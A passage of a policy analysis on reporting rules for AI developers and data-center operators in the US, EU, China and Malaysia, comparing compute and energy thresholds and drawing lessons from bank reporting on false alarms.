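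### Bills on frontier AI and data centers

The three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 focus on the companies that develop models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and mentions no duty on cloud operators. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to check developers. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

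Usage records could still become important under the SAFE AI draft, which would let a federal body require developers to observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input to limit. An evaluator could check the amount a developer reports using against its cloud provider's invoices, or against internal job records if the developer owns its data centers. The evaluator would get either kind of record from the developer.

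California came closer to regulating operators in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would have applied to operators of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, find out why it wanted the computing, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request. The bill covered both domestic and foreign customers, and operators could have determined from billing records alone when the duty applied.

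Some federal bills would put duties on operators, but for environmental reasons. The AI Environmental Impacts Act would require AI facilities with a load or capacity above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Based on the Meta site described earlier, 50 megawatts would supply about 28,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the bill would cover most sites that could host a frontier training run. The reports would be public except for confidential business information. A Senate bill from July 2026 would also require data centers to disclose their energy and water use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

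A regulator interested in training would learn little from a site's yearly energy total beyond an upper limit on what the site could have computed. But it could use the reports to identify sites worth a closer look without asking about any customer.

### Europe: developers report computing, operators report energy

The EU has both kinds of reporting, but in separate laws. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Llama 3.1 405B would be well above this threshold, which is a tenth of the US figure. The developer must also keep records of the computing, training time and energy used, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore them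 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate its total training compute either from chip-hours, as an operator would, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. A developer that rents chips could use its invoices for the first method, but the Act does not require the cloud operator to confirm the result.

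Under the Act's preamble, the training total includes the computing used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. If a developer runs one model for a month to write training material for another, that month of inference counts. An operator could measure the inference but could not tell from its records that the text was used for training, so its total could be too low even if its measurements were perfect.

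The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report once a year to an EU database, unless it serves only defence or civil protection. The report covers energy, water, waste heat, server and storage capacity, and the amount of data that entered and left during the year. Operators can take most of this from their meters and equipment lists. The Commission publishes only totals for larger areas, which protects individual sites' data.

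A few hundred AI chips are enough to reach 500 kilowatts, so the directive covers nearly every data center where somebody could train a large model. But a yearly total combines all customers and arrives long after most training runs have finished. The traffic figures also leave out data sent between chips, which is the most useful network traffic for recognising training.

The energy figures could still rule out some small sites. A 500-kilowatt site running all year uses about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours. A run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s at 34% utilisation takes about 8.3 million chip-hours. At 700 watts per chip, the chips alone would use 5.8 million kilowatt-hours, so the site could not have completed the run in a year. Newer chips do more work per unit of energy, which makes this check less reliable. The EU also did not design the two laws for comparison.

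### China and Malaysia

China does not appear to have a national rule that requires operators to report customers' training runs or chip-hours. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require some companies that offer AI services to the public to assess their security and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. But they set no compute threshold and mainly concern the service.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The law was written with cyberattacks in mind, so the logs may not include traffic between chips. Under the Energy Conservation Law, organizations that use the equivalent of at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year must report their energy use to the government annually. Converted by energy content, that is about 81 million kilowatt-hours, or a steady draw of roughly 9 megawatts, so large AI data centers would qualify.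 As in Europe, the energy reports do not show what the electricity was used for.

Malaysia may soon require more disclosure. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The two figures would be more useful together because comparing them could reveal unused or missing chips. If a data center imported 10,000 chips but drew only enough power for 4,000, the other 6,000 could be in storage or could have gone to another country.

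### What banks' reports cost in false alarms

Supporters of reporting by cloud operators often compare it to the rules for banks. US banks file two main kinds of report. They report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they suspect anyone, and they add up a customer's transactions over a day so that splitting a payment doesn't avoid the report. They also report activity that looks suspicious, which requires judgment. In the 2023 fiscal year, the US Treasury's financial crimes office received about 20.8 million cash transaction reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports.

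Judging which activity is suspicious enough to report can be expensive. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, published a survey of 19 banks that had spent around $2.4 billion in the previous year on suspicious-activity reporting and related work. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of reports that led law enforcement to follow up with the bank was 4%. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

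The institute represents banks that want lighter rules, and a report can help the police even if nobody calls the bank about it. But the pattern is to be expected when the target is rare. Banks also have a reason to report too much, since regulators can punish them for missing a criminal but rarely do so for reporting an innocent customer. A cloud operator required to report any transaction that "could result" in a large training run would probably report too much as well.

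AI reporting should produce far fewer alarms than bank reporting, because so few companies rent tens of thousands of chips, but each mistake could do more harm. A bank's false report usually ends up unread in a database. A false report about an AI developer could reveal the size and timing of a secret project to officials, or delay work on chips that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. Banks are not allowed to tell customers about their reports, but it would make more sense for the operator to ask an AI developer for an explanation before reporting, unless it suspects deliberate concealment.

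The automatic cash report seems the better model for AI, because an operator can apply a threshold based on chips or chip-hours to its existing bills without deciding whether anybody looks suspicious. Such thresholds need regular revision, though. The $10,000 limit dates from the early 1970s and has never risen with inflation, so it now covers many ordinary payments it was not meant to catch. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would likewise cover more customers each year as chips got cheaper.
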